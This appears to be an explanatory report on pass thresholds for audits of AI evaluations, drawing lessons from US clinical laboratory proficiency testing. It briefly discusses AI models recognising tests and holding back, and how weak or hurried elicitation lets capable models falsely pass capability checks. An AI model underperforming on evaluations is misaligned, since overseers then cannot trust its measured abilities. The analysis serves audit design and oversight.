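# Setting Pass Thresholds for Audits of AI Capability and Safety Evaluations

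## What a pass threshold decides in an AI audit

An AI audit is an outside examination of an AI system, of the tests that others have run on it, or of the company that built it. Some audits produce only a description, but others end in a verdict of pass or fail. For those, someone has to choose a pass threshold, the measured result that separates passing from failing. This practice is new in AI but long established in other fields. US clinical laboratories, for example, take proficiency tests in which an outside body sends them samples whose correct results it knows and grades their answers.

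SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do in biology, examined OpenAI's Astra model before its public release in 2026. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. That figure is the closest thing in this case to a pass threshold. OpenAI agreed to five days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, which drew on the nonprofit's own disclosure. The same evaluation would fail badly if the threshold were 20 days and pass if it were four.

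Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. If a regulator set the pass threshold at ten days because that is common practice, most evaluations would probably pass. The public would learn that evaluators had followed common practice, but not whether ten days is enough to find out what a model can do. Any threshold that nearly everyone already meets leaves the same doubt about whether common practice is good enough.

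A threshold is lenient if it passes performance too poor for the use that depends on it. The share of participants who pass does not show whether a threshold is lenient, since everyone may pass a demanding test because they are all good at the task, and half may fail a test that is still too easy. Any threshold also leads to two kinds of error, because measurements vary by chance and tests cover only part of what matters. A false pass accepts something that falls short of the required level, and a false fail rejects something that meets it. Moving the threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

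### What an audit can examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders, with secure and extensive access to information that the developer doesn't publish, rigorously check what it claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices by the standards that apply to them. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The definition covers claims, systems and practices, and each needs its own kind of pass threshold.

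The most obvious thing to set a threshold on is the system's performance. The threshold is then a score, such as the number of hazardous tasks a model completes or the number of harmful requests a filter stops.

An auditor can also examine whether the people running an evaluation had enough time, enough access to the model, and the skill to find a dangerous ability if it was there. SecureBio's four days are relevant to the question of time. An auditor could test the evaluators' skill on models whose abilities someone else already knew. How far a model's score can be trusted depends on the quality of the evaluation, but at present outsiders can often see little of how it was done. Companies' reports on new models can give little detail about how they reached their results, and Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, described transparency to NPR as "quite poor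 overall".

The third thing an audit can judge is a company's compliance with its own safety framework, the document in which a developer states which model abilities would worry it and what it will do when they appear. The auditor compares the company's conduct with the document and usually reports the finding in words. This verdict can differ from the other two. A developer can comply fully with an undemanding framework and still release a dangerous system, or fail a strict one by skipping a single test of a harmless system.

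Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the organisation as a whole, because risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance. A model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. They warn of "abstraction errors", where someone tests one component in isolation and treats the result as a verdict on the whole. That is a fair objection to any single score, but a pass for the whole company also has a weakness if it doesn't show which part met which standard. A bank that wants to know whether a filter works learns little from being told that the developer's governance is in order. So a verdict has to state what the auditor assessed, whether that was one component or the whole company.

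### Which way the score has to point

Most examinations reward effort. A laboratory does well in a proficiency test by measuring carefully. A check for dangerous capability can reward a lack of effort, because the developer passes if the model scores low. A model can score low because it lacks the ability or because nobody tried hard to bring it out. That effort, called elicitation, includes better instructions, useful tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training.

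Suppose that a regulator passes any model that solves at most 20% of a set of hazardous biology tasks. Write *L* for that limit, *c* for the share of tasks that the model could solve at its best, and *e* for the fraction of its ability that the tester brings out. The measured score is *e* × *c*, and the model passes whenever

*e* ≤ *L* / *c*.

A model that could solve 60% of the tasks falsely passes if the tester brings out a third of its ability or less, while one that could solve 25% falsely passes at four fifths or less, a shortfall that an honest but hurried team might well produce. These figures are invented, and real elicitation does not scale ability so neatly. But the pattern should hold more widely. Models just above the threshold are the easiest to pass by accident, and very capable ones pass only when the testing is poor.

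A safeguard must score high to pass. If the regulator requires a filter to stop at least 95% of harmful requests, a broken filter fails, so the developer has good reason to fix it before the test. But the result also depends on the tester's effort, because the tester plays the attacker, and weak attacks make a filter look strong. Whether a pass requires a high or low score is therefore only a first guide to who gains from a careless test. It also helps to ask whether more work by the tester would make a pass harder. It would in tests of dangerous capability and of safeguards under attack. In tests of ordinary usefulness, such as accuracy in summarising documents, more work makes a pass easier, and the developer will do that work without being asked.

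The same pull affects risk estimates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists it among the arguments against fixed limits on estimated risk, because a limit may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. In both cases, the party that wants a low number helps produce it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms to evaluators. METR, an evaluation nonprofit, has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power. This doesn't prove that anyone shortened a test to lower a score, since a crowded release schedule would explain SecureBio's four days equally well. But a short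 test can lower the score whatever the reason for it, and an auditor who applies a pass threshold to the score alone cannot tell whether the model is incapable or was tested too briefly.

Evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. If a model holds back, *e* falls even when the tester has done nothing wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, sees pretty strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks for goals beyond the task itself. That is reassuring about long-term scheming, but less so about models that behave differently simply because the questions look like an exam.

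A low score supports a pass only if there is also evidence about the evaluation that produced it. An auditor who applies a threshold to the score therefore needs a separate threshold for the evaluation.

### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

AI policy already uses the word "threshold" for other lines, and Koessler and colleagues separate three of them by what they measure.

| Kind of threshold | What it measures | What it is good for |
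|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Computation spent on training a model | A first filter, since it is easy to measure and to forecast |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do | A trigger for extra safeguards |
| Risk threshold | Likelihood and severity of harm | A principled basis for the others, so long as estimates stay unreliable |

A compute threshold is used to identify models that deserve a closer look. The EU AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the elementary calculations of training, and imposes stricter duties on providers of models above it. Training compute is a very imperfect proxy for danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for further scrutiny.

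Risk thresholds are common in older industries. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI equivalent might be a rule that a system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a given number of percentage points. But nobody can yet estimate such chances reliably for AI.

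Their remedy is to use the risk threshold indirectly. Someone first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to actual harm. Analysts use this risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back under. That level becomes the capability threshold. Developers base their decisions mainly on capability, which they can test more easily than risk.

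A pass threshold adds another link to this chain. It is a test result that an auditor accepts as a sign that the model lacks a capability. For example, the auditor may accept "solves no more than 20% of this set of tasks" as a sign that the model lacks the capability "can give expert help to a novice weapon-maker". The result may not reflect the capability if the tasks are badly chosen or the elicitation is weak. For that reason alone, the passing score should be some way below the score at which the capability would be present, so a regulator who copies the capability threshold into the audit leaves no room for error.

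A model that crosses a capability threshold has not necessarily broken any rule, but it now needs extra safeguards. In a pass-or-fail audit, "fail" on the dangerous-capability check can mean only that the developer may no longer argue that safeguards are unnecessary. The auditor then assesses the safeguards. One audit may therefore have two thresholds, with a low score needed to pass the capability check and a high score needed to pass the safeguards check. A headline saying that the model "failed" the first would mislead if its safeguards passed the second.

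Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them, and they oppose using one as the sole basis of a strict rule while risk estimates are this poor. Their position is a reason not to derive a pass mark mechanically from a risk figure, but a weaker reason not to have a pass mark at all. They see value in risk thresholds partly because companies act on the results and have less room for motivated reasoning about how much risk is tolerable. A pass threshold has the same merits, provided that someone sets it before the results come in. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much, which is a question of values that a developer's testing team has no special standing to answer.

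### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose another scale, four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. A reader could easily mistake these levels for pass marks. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor takes less for granted and examines the company's systems, processes and risks more broadly. At the fourth and highest level, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

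The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. The second level involves more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. The third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

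These levels measure how sure the auditor is that a system meets its requirement, regardless of how demanding that requirement is. For example, an audit at the fourth level could establish almost beyond doubt that a filter stops half of all harmful requests, but that is a very low requirement. A first-level audit could test the filter against a 99% requirement, though much of the evidence may come from the company's own records. A buyer therefore couldn't learn how well the filter works from a certificate that printed only "Level 4".

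The scale is relevant to the problem of direction. Where carelessness helps a developer pass, a low score is weak evidence if the auditors relied on the developer's test logs, and better evidence if they ran and strengthened the tests themselves. Brundage and colleagues ask that auditors be able to define their own metrics and criteria instead of merely validating those a company has picked. Otherwise, an audit could give a high level of assurance about a measure that the developer chose because it was easy to meet.

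### What current rules ask an auditor to find

The rules contain many numbers, most of which define who the law covers, by computing power or revenue, or how large a harm must be to count under the law.

The 10<sup>25</sup> figure in the EU AI Act is of this kind. For high-risk systems, a separate category, the Act requires the risk remaining after safeguards to be "judged to be acceptable", but the provision as Koessler and colleagues quote it sets no numerical limit. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 56, on codes of practice, calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, and the passage they quote also gives no number. NPR reports that the Act recommends, but does not require, that large developers engage outside evaluators.

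In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who would assess their safety practices. Desai (2026), in the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies to do this, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could honour the same pledge with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may assess, but the objection holds regardless. There is a similar gap in how results are judged, as neither Desai nor NPR reports any figure for how well a safeguard has to work before the assessor may call it effective.

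California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues on the law's implementation, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and empowering government bodies to verify their claims. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires annual third-party audits, so neither law creates a yearly audit verdict that a pass threshold would decide.

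Illinois went further with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315 and requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The act's numerical thresholds all define its scope. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and it counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

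The Illinois Act gives the auditor no pass threshold. The report has to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. That section requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses its own capability thresholds, write them into its framework, and follow the framework. The audit therefore covers the third object, compliance. An auditor can properly report full compliance by a company whose capability thresholds are so high that no model will reach them for years, and the word "substantially" leaves open how many departures from the framework are too many. The Act bars the auditor and developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The developer also has to publish a redacted copy of the report.

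California added two laws on auditors in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405 (text in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026), sets up a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone outside it from conducting audits of the controls that state law requires. A registered auditor's report must give the results and their basis, describe each deficiency, and state what the auditor could not assess and whether the company has kept to its internal safety standards. When registering, auditors must also explain the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy or validity of their methods. This last duty bears on the second object, the quality of the evaluation, but the law sets no minimum accuracy for those methods.

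Drafts of the companion law, SB 813, came closer to a state-backed pass line than the final version did. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records an early version that would have let private bodies certify AI models as safe and withdraw the certificate from any model that did not meet their requirements. In a lawsuit over harm, a certificate would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A later draft assigned the writing of standards to a state commission. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, these would have included a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an "advanced" one for systems that substantially exceed it.

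The enacted text includes neither the certificate nor the two standards. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text, a state agency has until 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Developers don't have to hire one of these auditors, and an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in court. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. If California does set a numerical pass threshold this way, auditors will probably propose the first candidates.

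## Choosing what the threshold answers to: need, natural variation or current practice

Anyone who proposes a pass threshold has to justify choosing that number over others. Clinical laboratories have long dealt with this problem, because every measurement of glucose or cholesterol contains some error and someone has to decide how much is too much. In a proficiency test, graders use an acceptance limit, which is how far a reported result may lie from the target value (the result they treat as correct) and still pass. With a limit of 8% and a target of 40, any result from 36.8 to 43.2 passes.

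The error limit for a medical test can be based on how much error patients can tolerate, how much the substance varies naturally in healthy people, or how well laboratories already perform. These bases often give different limits for the same test. Westgard QC, a company that trains laboratories in quality control, notes that German and Australian limits differ because the two countries define their goals differently, not because their doctors use the tests differently.

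### From Stockholm to Milan

In 1999, more than 100 specialists from 27 countries met in Stockholm and agreed on a ranking of the grounds then in use for setting limits on measurement error in medical laboratories. The draft text, in Westgard QC's *1999 Stockholm Consensus Statement* (1999), lists five levels, from most to least preferred. The first is the effect of measurement error on patients' outcomes in a specific clinical setting. The second is its effect on clinical decisions in general, which analysts can estimate from clinicians' opinions or from biological variation, the natural spread of a substance within one person and between people. The third is recommendations from expert bodies, and the fourth is goals set by regulators and organisers of proficiency tests. The fifth is the "state of the art", meaning the performance that laboratories have been shown to achieve.

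In 2014, the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine held a conference in Milan to revise the list. *Defining analytical performance specifications* (Sandberg, Fraser and colleagues, 2015) reported the result, a shorter ranking of three models.

| Milan model | What the limit rests on | Place in the Stockholm ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Effect on patients' outcomes, studied directly or through the decisions that lead to them | Levels 1 and 2 |
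| 2 | Biological variation | Part of level 2 |
| 3 | State of the art | Level 5 |

Expert recommendations and regulators' goals no longer have their own level. Westgard, in *Setting specifications for setting specifications for...*, describes the change as mostly a merger of three old levels into the state of the art. That seems fair, since a committee's number that isn't based on outcomes or biology is probably based on what laboratories can already do. Westgard thinks the real advance is recognizing that not every test can use the best basis.

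The Milan group still prefers the first two models, but it recommends listing which model suits each test. Sandberg and colleagues also want anyone who proposes a limit to state its rationale, its source and the quality of the evidence. The ranking applies only when the data are good at every level, so a poor outcome study does not automatically outrank good data on biological variation.

### Why need is hard to measure

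The argument for starting from need is that people take laboratory tests for their health, so the limit on error should fall at the point where more error would do more harm than patients can accept. In *Setting analytical performance specifications based on outcome studies*, Horvath, Bossuyt and colleagues regard every other basis for the limit as an approximation to this one.

The ideal study would randomly assign patients to one of two versions of a test that differ in accuracy. In an example from Horvath and colleagues, some people with symptoms of a heart attack would get an older test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and the rest would get a more sensitive one. Doctors would respond to positive and negative results in the same way in both groups, and researchers would then compare deaths, readmissions or quality of life over 90 days.

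Very few such studies exist. A test affects health only through the decisions that follow it, so a small gain in accuracy usually has an even smaller effect on outcomes, and a trial needs very many patients to detect it. Doctors also use the same test for different purposes, which no single trial can cover. If the outcome takes years to appear, other treatments make the comparison harder to interpret, and manufacturers may have replaced the test before the trial ends. Once a trial has shown a test is worth having, another trial of a slightly more accurate version seems less urgent.

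The studies that do exist can contradict expectations. People who take the blood thinner warfarin need regular checks on how fast their blood clots. In the randomised trials that Horvath and colleagues cite, patients who tested themselves with portable devices and managed their own treatment had fewer dangerous clots and fewer deaths, with no more harm from bleeding. Specialists had assumed that the devices, which are less accurate than laboratory tests, could lead to wrong doses. The patients probably did better because they tested more often and adjusted their doses more closely. A regulator who had required laboratory accuracy from the devices would have kept a better treatment from these patients.

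Milan's first model also accepts indirect evidence, which is much cheaper to collect. Researchers first check whether a difference in accuracy changes how doctors classify patients. If not, they can set the limit at the less accurate level. If so, they need further evidence on how misclassification affects patients' health. In one study of dialysis patients, the number who met a treatment target differed by 16% depending on which version of a hormone test the laboratory used. That difference is clearly enough to change treatment, but it doesn't show how much harm the worse version did.

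### Limits for glucose meters

Glucose is one of the easier cases because a nurse or patient often doses insulin directly from the reading. Horvath and colleagues describe a simulation by Karon and colleagues of bedside meters in intensive care units that kept patients' glucose within a tight range. Meters with a total error of 20% could lead to large dosing mistakes that drove glucose dangerously low. At 15%, such mistakes were very infrequent, and at 10% staff could use the meters safely. The simulation links each limit to a consequence, but someone still has to decide whether "very infrequent" is good enough.

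For home glucose meters, clinicians have charted the consequences of errors on an error grid, which plots the meter's reading against the true glucose level. Zones on the grid grade each pair of values by the harm that could follow if the patient acted on the reading. If the true level is 60 mg/dL, which is low, and the meter shows 180, the patient may take insulin and push the level lower still, so this pair lies in a dangerous zone. A reading of 360 when the true level is 300 is 20% too high, but it lies in the safest zone because both values are far above normal and the treatment would be much the same.

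ISO 15197, the international standard for home meters, combines the grid with a limit on error. Under its 2013 edition, at least 95% of results must lie within 15 mg/dL of the reference value when glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% at higher levels. 99% must also fall in the two safest zones of the grid. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in its 2020 guidance, asks for 95% of results within 15% and 99% within 20% across the whole range. The FDA's criteria are stricter at low glucose levels. At 60 mg/dL, 15% is 9 mg/dL, while the ISO standard allows 15 mg/dL.

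Under the Milan statement, the same test can have different limits for different uses. For glucose, Sandberg and colleagues suggest basing the limit on simulation in critical care, on outcome studies for self-monitoring in type 1 diabetes, and on biological variation where a more general limit is enough.

Even a limit based on need depends on somebody's judgement. Westgard QC's *No Consenus, No Hierarchy of Prague*, a commentary on a later conference, reports that clinicians asked how much error is allowable often answer "None". It also criticises simulations as "assumption shopping", since different assumptions lead to different limits. At the conference, Graham Jones argued that a purely clinical limit is impossible, because clinicians learned what to expect from the tests they already use. This is a strong objection to any survey of clinicians, but a weaker one to a simulation like Karon's,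 in which a protocol sets the dose from the reading, regardless of what the doctor is used to.

### Deriving a limit from natural variation

Most laboratories that want a better basis for their thresholds than current practice use biological variation, the day-to-day changes in a person's results that occur even in good health. *Internal quality control* attributes its wide use to the difficulty of relating measurement error directly to patient care. Doctors already have to allow for biological variation, so a measurement error that is small compared with it should rarely change how they interpret a result.

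Two figures describe the variation. CVi is the variation within one person around their usual level, and CVg is the variation between different people's usual levels. Each is a standard deviation as a percentage of the average. The usual limit is

allowable total error = 0.25 × √(CVi² + CVg²) + 1.65 × 0.5 × CVi.

Fraser and Petersen published this formula in 1993, according to Sandberg, Coskun and colleagues (2024) in *Analytical performance specifications based on biological variation data*. They intended it for grading schemes in which each laboratory reports a single result for a sample. A single wrong result could come from a constant error, such as a machine that always reads high, or from random scatter, so the formula allows for both.

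The term 0.5 × CVi is the allowance for random scatter. The squares of independent variations add, so the total spread in the results the doctor sees is √(CVi² + (0.5 × CVi)²), or about 1.12 × CVi. A laboratory at this limit therefore adds about 12% to the variation that the patient's body produces. There is no biological reason for the 12% figure. Sandberg and colleagues (2024) call it arbitrary and suggest that 0.5 may have appealed simply because it is a "nice and easy" number.

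Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.65 gives a near-worst-case random error. If random errors are normally distributed, 95% of results lie below a point 1.65 standard deviations above their average. A one-sided figure is enough because the constant error has already shifted the results in one direction.

The first term is the allowance for constant error, or bias. The square root combines both kinds of variation into the total spread of results among healthy people. Laboratories use that spread to set the reference interval, which contains the middle 95% of healthy people's results. If a laboratory always reads high by a quarter of the spread, the share of healthy people above the upper end of the interval rises from 2.5% to about 4.4%, so more of them look ill. When Gowans and co-workers proposed the limit of a quarter in 1988, they accepted up to 4.6% of healthy people beyond each end.

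For example, *Desirable Biological Variation Database specifications* (Ricos, Alvarez and colleagues, 2014) gives a CVi of 3.2% and a CVg of 4.75% for albumin, a protein in the blood, based on 24 papers.

- Allowance for bias: 0.25 × √(3.2² + 4.75²) = 1.43%
- Allowance for random error: 1.65 × 0.5 × 3.2 = 2.64%
- Allowable total error: 1.43 + 2.64 = 4.07%

The US acceptance limit for albumin in proficiency testing (PT) is 8%, about twice the biological limit of 4.07%. Regulators proposed it in 2019 under CLIA, the US law on clinical laboratories, to replace a limit of 10% (Westgard and Westgard, 2019, *2019: CLIA proposed changes to PT acceptable limits*), and made it final in 2022. Biological limits come in three grades, and 4.07% is the middle one, "desirable". The most relaxed grade, "minimum", is one and a half times as wide, or 6.1% for albumin, which is still narrower than the US limit.

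A laboratory with no bias could have random error of about 4.1% and still get 95% of its albumin results within 8%. That error would be larger than the patient's own variation of 3.2%. It would increase the variation the doctor sees by about 62%, while the biological standard allows an increase of 12%. A laboratory this imprecise would pass under the limit, though this doesn't mean that any laboratory performs so badly.

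The US regulator's final rule, CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022), reserves these limits for scoring proficiency tests and says that laboratories should not use them to set their own performance specifications. Westgard and Westgard infer that the limits may be less demanding than patient care requires. If so, passing the proficiency test does not show that a laboratory is accurate enough for a patient's treatment.

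The US limit is sometimes the narrower one. For alanine aminotransferase, an enzyme used to check the liver, Ricos and colleagues give a biological limit of 27.48%, while the 2019 US proposal was 15%. The enzyme varies so much within a healthy person that the formula allows a large measurement error. A laboratory could meet the biological limit with work that would seem careless today. A limit based on natural variation can therefore be either lenient or strict, and whether a 27% error would harm anyone depends on what doctors do with the result.

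The formula makes the allowance too large. Gowans derived the bias term assuming almost no random error, and the random term ignores bias, so adding them lets a laboratory use both allowances in full. Sandberg and colleagues find no mathematical basis for the sum and conclude that it overestimates the allowable error. Fraser, one of the formula's inventors, told them that he now considers the concept outdated. He objects particularly to CVg, which changes with the population studied, and thinks laboratories ought to eliminate bias. Without bias, the allowance for measurement uncertainty would be 2 × 0.5 × CVi, or 3.2% for albumin. Uncertainty and total error are slightly different quantities, but the US limit looks wide by either measure.

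The limit also depends on the quality of the variation data. For calcium, the 2014 database gave an allowable total error of 2.55%. Its successor, which includes only studies that have passed a quality check, gives 2.3%. In the newer data, the plausible range for CVg is 1.1% to 5.0%, so with CVi unchanged, the limit could lie between about 2.0% and 2.8%. *Analytical Sigma metrics* warns that if the trend towards smaller values continues, the limits may become too tight for any method on the market to meet.

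When current technology can't meet a limit, some specialists would call the limit a "goal" instead. Westgard QC describes this change as either an admission of defeat or an acknowledgement of reality. A regulator whose limit is out of reach can fail everyone or pass work that falls short. Neither option is attractive, but the regulator could publish the goal next to the pass threshold so that readers can see the gap.

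### What current practice can and cannot justify

A great advantage of using current practice is that the data already exist, since every round of proficiency testing shows how far laboratories are from the target value. A limit based on those results is also feasible because it reflects what laboratories already achieve. Feasibility matters because patients may be worse off with no test than with an imperfect one. Haeckel, Wosniok and Streichert (2015), in *Optimizing the use of the “state-of-the-art” performance criteria*, add that state-of-the-art and biological limits are more objective than limits based on expert opinion.

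The Milan statement defines the state of the art as the best performance that is technically achievable, but also allows it to be defined as the performance that a certain percentage of laboratories achieve. The first definition can be very demanding. Under the second, whoever picks the percentage also picks the pass rate. If the limit is the error that 95% of laboratories stay within, 95% will pass the first time, however good or dangerous their work is.

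Many of the original US limits accepted any result within three standard deviations of the average for laboratories using similar methods. If results follow a bell curve, about 99.7% fall inside that range. If all the laboratories became half as accurate, the range would double in width and the same share would pass. Such a limit can identify a laboratory that is much worse than its peers, but it cannot reveal that the whole group is too inaccurate.

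Organisers of proficiency tests have become less likely to base thresholds on current practice, or the "state of the art", but many still do. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* cites a 1996 European review in which 56% of programmes used the state of the art, 25% expert opinion and 19% biological variation. In a 2017 survey, 38% used the state of the art and 42% biological variation. The two surveys may have covered different programmes, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

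*Applying the Milan models to setting analytical performance specifications* proposes using information from all three models for each test, while considering the risk that an error poses in the test's actual use. This is sensible as long as each kind of information is used for the right question. Needs and, less directly, biological variation help determine where the limit should be. Current practice shows how many laboratories would fail at that limit and how much they would need to improve. The Milan statement uses current practice in much this way, saying that the technology has to improve if even the best laboratories fall short of what patients need.

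### Leniency as distance from need

Let *N* be the largest error at which a result still serves its purpose, and let *L* be the acceptance limit. The threshold is lenient if *L* is greater than *N*, and *L* − *N* measures how lenient it is. Where a high score is good, as in a test of an AI system's safeguards, leniency is instead the score that safe use requires minus the score that earns a pass.

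The pass rate depends on the limit, *L*, and on how accurate the laboratories are, but not on the need, *N*. Suppose patients need errors no larger than 5%, and laboratories have no bias. In one country the limit is 5% and random error is 1.5%. Fewer than one result in a thousand misses the limit, even though it is exactly as strict as patients need. In another country the limit is 10% and random error is 8%. About 21% of results miss the limit, even though it is twice as wide as it should be. Someone who saw only the miss rates would probably think the first country's limit was the more lenient one.

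For albumin, *L* is 8%. If the biological figure of 4.07% were the true need, the limit would be lenient by almost four percentage points. But the 4.07% doesn't come from studying patient outcomes, and the warfarin trials are a reason not to assume that less accurate results always lead to worse care. If doctors would make the same decisions with an 8% error as with a 4% error, the US limit isn't lenient. The gap is a good reason to suspect that it is, and a study of how albumin errors change treatment could confirm this or rule it out.

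A high pass rate is still useful once somebody has estimated the need, because it shows how many laboratories would fail under a stricter limit. If laboratories with a random error of 1.5% are working under a 10% limit, and research then shows that patients need a 5% limit, the regulator can adopt it at once and almost no laboratories will fail.

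## How US regulators set the limits for clinical laboratories

By 2022, most US limits for proficiency tests were 30 years old, and laboratories had become much more accurate over that time. The regulator had estimates of biological variation for many tests and years of graded results, but no outcome studies showing how much error patients can tolerate. It based the new limits mainly on the graded results. Some proposals for auditing AI would copy this scheme, so it is important to understand what passing means.

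### From five samples to a suspended certificate

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require proficiency testing for US laboratories that perform anything beyond the simplest tests. According to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that enforces the law, 36,777 of the 246,143 laboratories certified as of January 2017 had to take part.

Each laboratory enrols with an approved programme run by a nonprofit organisation or a government body. Three times a year, the programme sends the laboratory five samples for each analyte (the substance or property being measured). Staff must test these samples the same way they test patients' samples, and the programme then grades each result against the acceptance limit.

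A laboratory passes the round, or "event", with a score of at least 80%, or four correct results out of five. The 2022 rule raised this to 100% for laboratories that check blood for unexpected antibodies before a transfusion, because a missed antibody can make a patient react to the new blood. The rule also lowered the requirement for identifying blood cells from 90% to 80%. With five samples, only a perfect score could meet the 90% requirement.

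A laboratory that skips an event scores zero, and one that fails must correct the problem and keep a record of the correction for two years. Under the online US federal regulations (eCFR), failing two events in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful performance". With three events a year, CMS estimates that identifying a poor laboratory this way takes eight months.

The government can then suspend, limit or revoke the laboratory's certificate for the analyte it failed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives the example of a laboratory that measures cholesterol in three ways. The laboratory enters only its main method in the proficiency test, but a sanction applies to all three. To be reinstated, the laboratory must pass two proficiency testing events in a row, according to *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories Performing Nonwaived Testing*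 in the Code of Federal Regulations. An older text in the Code, *Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, also requires the suspension to last at least six months.

All this assumes that the laboratory did its own work. Some laboratories have sent their samples to another laboratory, compared the answers, and changed the results they had already entered online. In 2019 CMS proposed that programmes either accept only one submission or record every change. Programmes and laboratories objected to the expense, and CMS dropped the proposal.

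### Whose average counts as correct

The target value usually comes from the participants' own results. The programme sorts laboratories into peer groups that use similar instruments, methods and chemicals, discards extreme results, and treats each group's average as the correct answer for that group. The target could also come from a reference method, a measurement procedure accurate enough to establish what a sample contains.

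Programmes compare laboratories with peers that use the same machine because the test samples are not fresh blood. Manufacturers process them to survive storage and the post, and a processed sample can behave differently from fresh blood in a way that depends on the machine. Grading every laboratory against one value would penalise some for an error that never affects their patients. But grading within a peer group also hides errors that its members share. Suppose every machine of one model reads albumin 10% too high, in patients' blood as well as in the test samples. When the true value is 40, its users report about 44, the programme takes 44 as their target, and they pass. If the programme graded them against the true value with a limit of 8%, they would all fail.

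CMS acknowledges that peer grouping makes the limits more tolerant for most analytes than a reference method would. The old rules allowed it only where a programme had shown scientifically that the samples caused the difference in results. Programmes typically skipped this step because it was slow and expensive, and the new rule no longer requires it. But CMS refused to let programmes define peer groups by production batch, because results from a faulty batch of chemicals would then be compared only with each other.

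Disagreement among laboratories can also help them pass. If too few results agree on a sample, the programme declares it ungradable and gives every laboratory credit. A laboratory that would miss one sample in five has a 26% chance of failing an event with five graded samples, but only an 18% chance if one of them is ungradable. One commenter warned that a narrower limit for lead in blood would make more samples ungradable. Laboratories could therefore receive more automatic credit under a stricter limit, at least for analytes on which they already disagree.

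### Re-scoring two years of old results

CMS and CDC began with published limits based on biological variation. They then asked the programmes to regrade past results under two or three candidate limits for each analyte. The exercise reproduced two years of testing, or 30 samples, for each of 84 analytes, 27 of them new to the scheme.

For each candidate limit, the agencies looked at the miss rate, which is the share of laboratories whose result on a sample fell outside the limit. They wanted a rate of 1% to 2%, the same as the programmes had observed under the old limits. A final set of simulations graded the results by peer group, as the programmes normally do, and estimated how many laboratories would fail a whole event.

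A regulator can narrow its limits and still expect about as many misses. The likely reason is that many misses are blunders, such as a miscopied number, that fall outside both the old and new limits. If so, the narrower limit would catch few additional laboratories, because most careful work already lay well inside it.

CMS had data on biological variation for 53 of the analytes for which it proposed percentage limits. For 34 of them, the proposed limit was at least as tight as the limit based on biological variation. For the other 19 it was looser, because CMS judged that laboratories could not meet the biological limit with current methods. CMS may have used the "minimal" biological threshold for this comparison, since it refers to that threshold elsewhere. If so, fewer than 34 would meet the stricter "desirable" threshold. These counts also describe the limits proposed in 2019, some of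 which CMS later changed.

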